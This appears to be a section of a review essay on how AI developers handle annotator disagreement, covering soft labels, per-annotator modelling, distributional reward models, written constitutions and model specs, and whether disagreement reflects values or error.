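The simplest alternative is to delete the items people disagree about, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for ETHICS. Deleting them from the test set raises a model's score even if the model has not improved. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) uses 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each judged sexist or not by three native speakers of the relevant dialect. The speakers disagreed on 31% of the test comments. GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on majority labels were wrong on 30 to 45% of these contested comments, but on 9 to 23% of the unanimous ones. A model that was wrong on 37% of the contested comments and 15% of the unanimous ones would be wrong on 22% of all test comments, and deleting the contested ones would cut its error rate to 15%.

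Deleting disputed labels is reasonable if most of them are mistakes, or if a test is only meant to check whether a model gives answers that nearly everyone agrees on. But three annotators often agree by chance, so many comments that divide the wider community would look undisputed. Users will also still ask disputed questions, and the model will have to answer them using patterns it learned from easy ones.

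### Soft labels and single votes

Soft labels keep the disputed items and train the model on the share of votes for each answer, as Xu and colleagues did with the votes of Strasbourg judges. Bazaid and Zubiaga offer a better test, because disagreement is much more common in the Arabic data they used than at Strasbourg. Soft labels barely changed the macro F1 of the two smaller models (0.774, compared with 0.765 for majority labels). They brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight comparisons, but moved predictions on unanimous comments further from the votes in six. Soft labels probably made the models less confident about all comments, as temperature scaling did with the Strasbourg forecasts.

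A soft label based on three votes can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%, even if 60% of a community would call a comment sexist. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) tests a simple alternative, which is to use one randomly drawn vote per item as the label in each pass through the training data. Averaged over many passes, the target is the same as a soft label. But on CIFAR-10 pictures, each relabelled by about 50 people, this method did better than soft labels when only a few votes per picture were available. With all the votes, the two methods tied. A result on pictures of animals and vehicles may not hold for moral questions, but the method takes little extra work to try.

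Soft labels can also lower standard scores such as F1. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), ordinary labels gave the best F1 for recognising emotions in text, while soft labels better matched the annotators' uncertainty. A developer has to decide whether F1 or matching that uncertainty matters more.

### Individual annotators and chosen juries

Another approach is to predict each annotator's answer separately and then combine the predictions. This uses information about who disagreed, which a soft label of 60% leaves out. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 15 teams predicted either the distribution of votes or the answers of particular people. The three teams that best predicted distributions all predicted individual answers first.

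The gains were sometimes small. On a dataset about irony with 506 annotators, the winning system got 28.9% of individual answers wrong, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common answer. No other team clearly beat that baseline. The winners gave their language model examples of each annotator's earlier answers, which helped a great deal, whereas age, gender and other personal details made almost no difference. Errors were much lower on two small datasets with four annotators each, but the best systems there also used the annotators' written explanations, which can reveal the label. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well the systems predict new annotators' answers.

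Few annotators label enough items to train a model of their own. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) therefore groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This worked better than training on majority labels or using one model per person, and it took less computing.

A developer that can predict individual people's judgments can choose whose judgments to count. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of simulated people. The method learns a few basic reward functions that everyone shares and gives each annotator a personal set of weights on them. One function might reward frankness and another kindness, and an annotator's reward for an answer would be, say, 70% of the first plus 30% of the second. A democratic procedure then uses the jury to filter the possible outcomes, and the jury can change as opinions change.

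The choice of jurors can decide the result. Suppose 80% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer answer A. On average, a jury with equal numbers of each will favour A by 60 to 40, but a jury of three younger and nine older people will be evenly split. More data about the shoplifting question cannot settle which jury is right.

These methods also need many answers from each person, and developers are tempted to let AI simulate the missing ones. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Should We Listen to More?* that simulators predict some people's answers much less accurately than others', so those people are poorly represented in training. Their method collects a limited number of real human answers where it estimates they will help most. It predicted preferences more accurately on four collections of role-play conversations, including for people not in the training data.

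### Rewards with a spread

The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish two kinds of 60/40 split. In one, everybody finds answers A and B about equally good and chooses almost at random. In the other, 60% of people strongly favour A and 40% strongly favour B. Both produce a reward gap of 0.41.

Distributional reward models try to separate them by giving each answer a range of rewards instead of one number. In the most common version, each answer has a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and

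P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 60/40 split means that the fraction in brackets is about 0.25. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that votes alone cannot pin down its parts. Multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten changes no predicted vote, so the model can fit the data perfectly and still report a meaningless amount of disagreement.

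They solve this by adding two yes/no labels for each answer, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If those thresholds are set at 0 and 1, an answer that 84% of people would call acceptable and 50% would call good must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. An answer that only 69% would call acceptable and 50% would call good has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so it is much more divisive.

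The method predicted preferences better than the methods it was compared with on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. However, the extra labels in these experiments came from other reward models and AI judges, so the fitted spread depends partly on those models' outputs. A developer who wants to measure human disagreement should pay people for the labels.

A normal curve has a single peak, so it also describes two opposed camps poorly. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows several peaks, and its model produced them more often for answers that people disagreed on more. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps several reward functions, chosen so that the share of functions that score A higher matches the share of people who prefer A. Five functions, three of which score A higher, would represent the shoplifting votes exactly. The paper proves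 that a fairly small set of functions can come close to matching every comparison in a dataset, although finding the best set may be hard.

Even with a better reward model, the developer has to decide what the policy should do. If training maximises the mean reward with a low penalty, the policy still collapses onto answer A. The developer could instead penalise divisive answers or maximise the reward of the least satisfied group, but these are moral choices.

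### Showing both views, or passing the question on

A chatbot can present both A and B instead of choosing between them. It can say that most people would report the friend and many would talk to them first, and explain why. This is the most natural way to treat a dispute about values, but it has much less experimental support than the methods above. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diversity can end up training the model towards one selected answer, losing the other acceptable ones. Presenting several views also makes answers longer and can make a fringe opinion look like a serious alternative. It doesn't help when a model has to act, because an AI agent that finds evidence of fraud in a company's accounts can't both report it and keep quiet.

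The model could instead abstain, or refer disputed questions to a person. It would first have to recognise those questions, and Bazaid and Zubiaga found that none of their models did so reliably. One model trained on soft labels marked 56% of the Egyptian comments as contested, when the annotators had disagreed on only 25%. Its scores imply that it caught about 17 of every 25 contested comments, while flagging 56% of all comments at random would catch 14. GPT-5.6 Terra, asked to predict the votes, ranked a contested comment above a unanimous one only 54 to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

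*Diffusion Reward Models* reports using the spread of its rewards to decide when to abstain on a benchmark of questions with correct answers. A spread that predicts errors in arithmetic may not predict when people disagree about modesty.

Referring a question to a person helps most if that person knows more than the model or has the authority to decide. If moderators split 60/40 on a question, one chosen at random will give the minority's answer 40% of the time, so the outcome depends on who is chosen, much as the outcome of an asylum claim depends on the judge.

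### Written principles and how models read them

Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers against such a list, and its judgments replace many of the human votes. People then disagree about what the principles mean instead of how to vote.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues turned Anthropic's published principles into 56 rules and asked five open models whether the answers in real chatbot conversations complied with them. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85% of conversations.

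Counting only unanimous results exaggerates disagreement, as it did with the trial judges who read the same 20 files. Many of the conversations probably also had little to do with the rule. It is hard to say whether a soup recipe shows a desire solely for humanity's benefit, and models could easily disagree about that without disagreeing about anything morally important.

The study tried two remedies from law. The first was to tell the models how to interpret the rules, for example narrowly by their text alone or broadly by their purpose. These instructions usually reduced disagreement on the five rules tested, but different instructions helped with different rules. The second was to have a language model rewrite the rules, as a legislature might amend a vague statute. One rewrite changed "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty to "must not promote or condone" them, and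 the entropy of the verdicts on that rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

The rewriting reduced disagreement partly by making the rule less demanding. The soup recipe clearly passes the second rule but arguably fails the first, because it does nothing to oppose torture. Even so, most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. The near-perfect agreement also may not extend to other models or to people, because the "interpreters" in these tests were a single model given 12 different instructions.

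*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses much more detailed definitions. The one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with decision rules and worked examples. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. Disagreement between pairs of models was up to 57 times lower with the detailed definitions than with one-paragraph definitions. Three models reading the full definition of non-violent crime disagreed on 8% of test conversations, while three people reading the same document disagreed on 30%. For harassment, the difference was only about two conversations out of 392.

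When the human and AI majorities differed, the researchers found that annotators had often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, or had reacted to an alarming phrase without applying the rules. Much of that disagreement was plainly error. The study gives less support to the idea that detailed rules resolve disputes about values. Someone at the company had to decide whether harsh criticism of a public figure counts as harassment, and the models then applied that decision consistently. A different company could write 300 lines of rules based on the opposite decision and get the same level of agreement.

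Longer documents can also contradict themselves. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI differed substantially on more than 70,000 of these requests. The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five failed to comply with it on 1.1% of a random sample of requests and on 5.1% of those where they had differed most.

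If five models give different answers and all of them violate the specification, compliance may be impossible, and the researchers did find conflicting principles. But the three AI models used to judge compliance agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, and the count of violations includes answers they labeled ambiguous. Some apparent violations are therefore disputes over what the specification means.

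### Borrowing from the courts

Courts have dealt with vague and conflicting rules for centuries, and some researchers want AI developers to copy their methods. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) defines legal alignment as designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods, and treats it as a supplement to other approaches. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) compares training data to precedent, since in both cases past decisions guide new ones. But judges can use the reasons given in a precedent to decide how far it applies, while most preference labels come without reasons, so a model has to infer whether somebody chose one response over another for its honesty, its kindness or its length.

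Collecting reasons along with labels would be a sensible first step. Appeals are harder to copy because, as He et al. note, AI training has nothing like the higher courts that police how lower courts interpret a statute. At present, a company writes its principles, chooses the model that interprets them and trains on the results, so it acts as both legislature and court. A ruling's authority comes from the institution behind it as well as from its consistency. A company's ruling that "harm" includes damage to reputation could make a chatbot more predictable, but people who think the ruling is wrong would have no particular reason to accept it.

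### Is disagreement information or error?

The choice between these methods depends partly on an older argument about what disagreement is. One side holds that it is information developers should preserve. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that a better task design would resolve from "irreducible" disagreement that follows annotators' party, race or gender. On this view, people with different lives see different things in the same text, and a majority label only records which group had more members among the annotators. In the Arabic data, models flagged 19 insulting generalisations about women that the majority had labelled not sexist. One annotator had labelled 14 of these sexist, but a model that agreed with that annotator was scored as wrong.

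The other side replies that a pattern in people's answers does not make the answers right. A whole group can share a mistake, and a view that is common among older men may still be open to change through argument. In many past societies most people wrongly accepted slavery, and a model trained to reproduce their votes, whether as a majority label or as an accurate 90/10 split, would have given answers that favored it. If moral questions have better and worse answers, as Dworkin thought legal ones do, the aim should be to find the better answers, and stronger models might help by identifying facts and arguments that hurried annotators miss.

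But a model's disagreement with people is not evidence that its answer is better. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist the comment "Sister, the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice", which all three Egyptian annotators had judged not sexist. The model may have detected a restriction on women that the annotators missed because they were used to it, or it may have misclassified ordinary religious advice. Bazaid and Zubiaga say that their data can't settle which. Anyone overruling the annotators needs an argument that does not rest on the model's general ability.

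Both sides are right about some items. Some disagreements reflect values and others reflect mistakes, and the harm from confusing the two depends on which is taken for the other. Suppose that 30% of annotators prefer a medical answer because they missed that it recommends a dangerous dose. If the developer preserves that split as though it were a difference in values, a policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer and is trained with β = 1 will give the dangerous one 30% of the time. With β = 0.1, the setting that nearly erased the minority view in the shoplifting case, it will do so about once in 5,000 answers, which could save lives.

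The opposite mistake is to treat a real 60/40 division over values as noise. The model then gives millions of people the same advice with great confidence. This mistake is harder to notice because the test uses the majority label too, so the model's scores look fine. Engineers may also waste effort trying to raise accuracy above its ceiling. The harm from a dangerous dose is more immediate, so safety questions with a factual answer deserve the strictest correction, but not every question on which annotators differ should be treated this way.

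Developers therefore need to sort disagreements by cause before choosing a method. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends collecting repeated judgments to find out whether variation comes from an ambiguous item, a person's stable tendency, a difference between groups or a change of context. Annotators can also review the reasons for their labels, as they did for the VariErr dataset, which Leonardelli and colleagues used in their competition. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each answer, and then all four assessed whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably found a mistake.

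The same procedure would be less decisive for the shoplifting question. An annotator might reject the explanation "loyalty matters more than a stolen lipstick" because it overlooks something, or because they rank loyalty lower. The procedure would still identify people who had misread the question.
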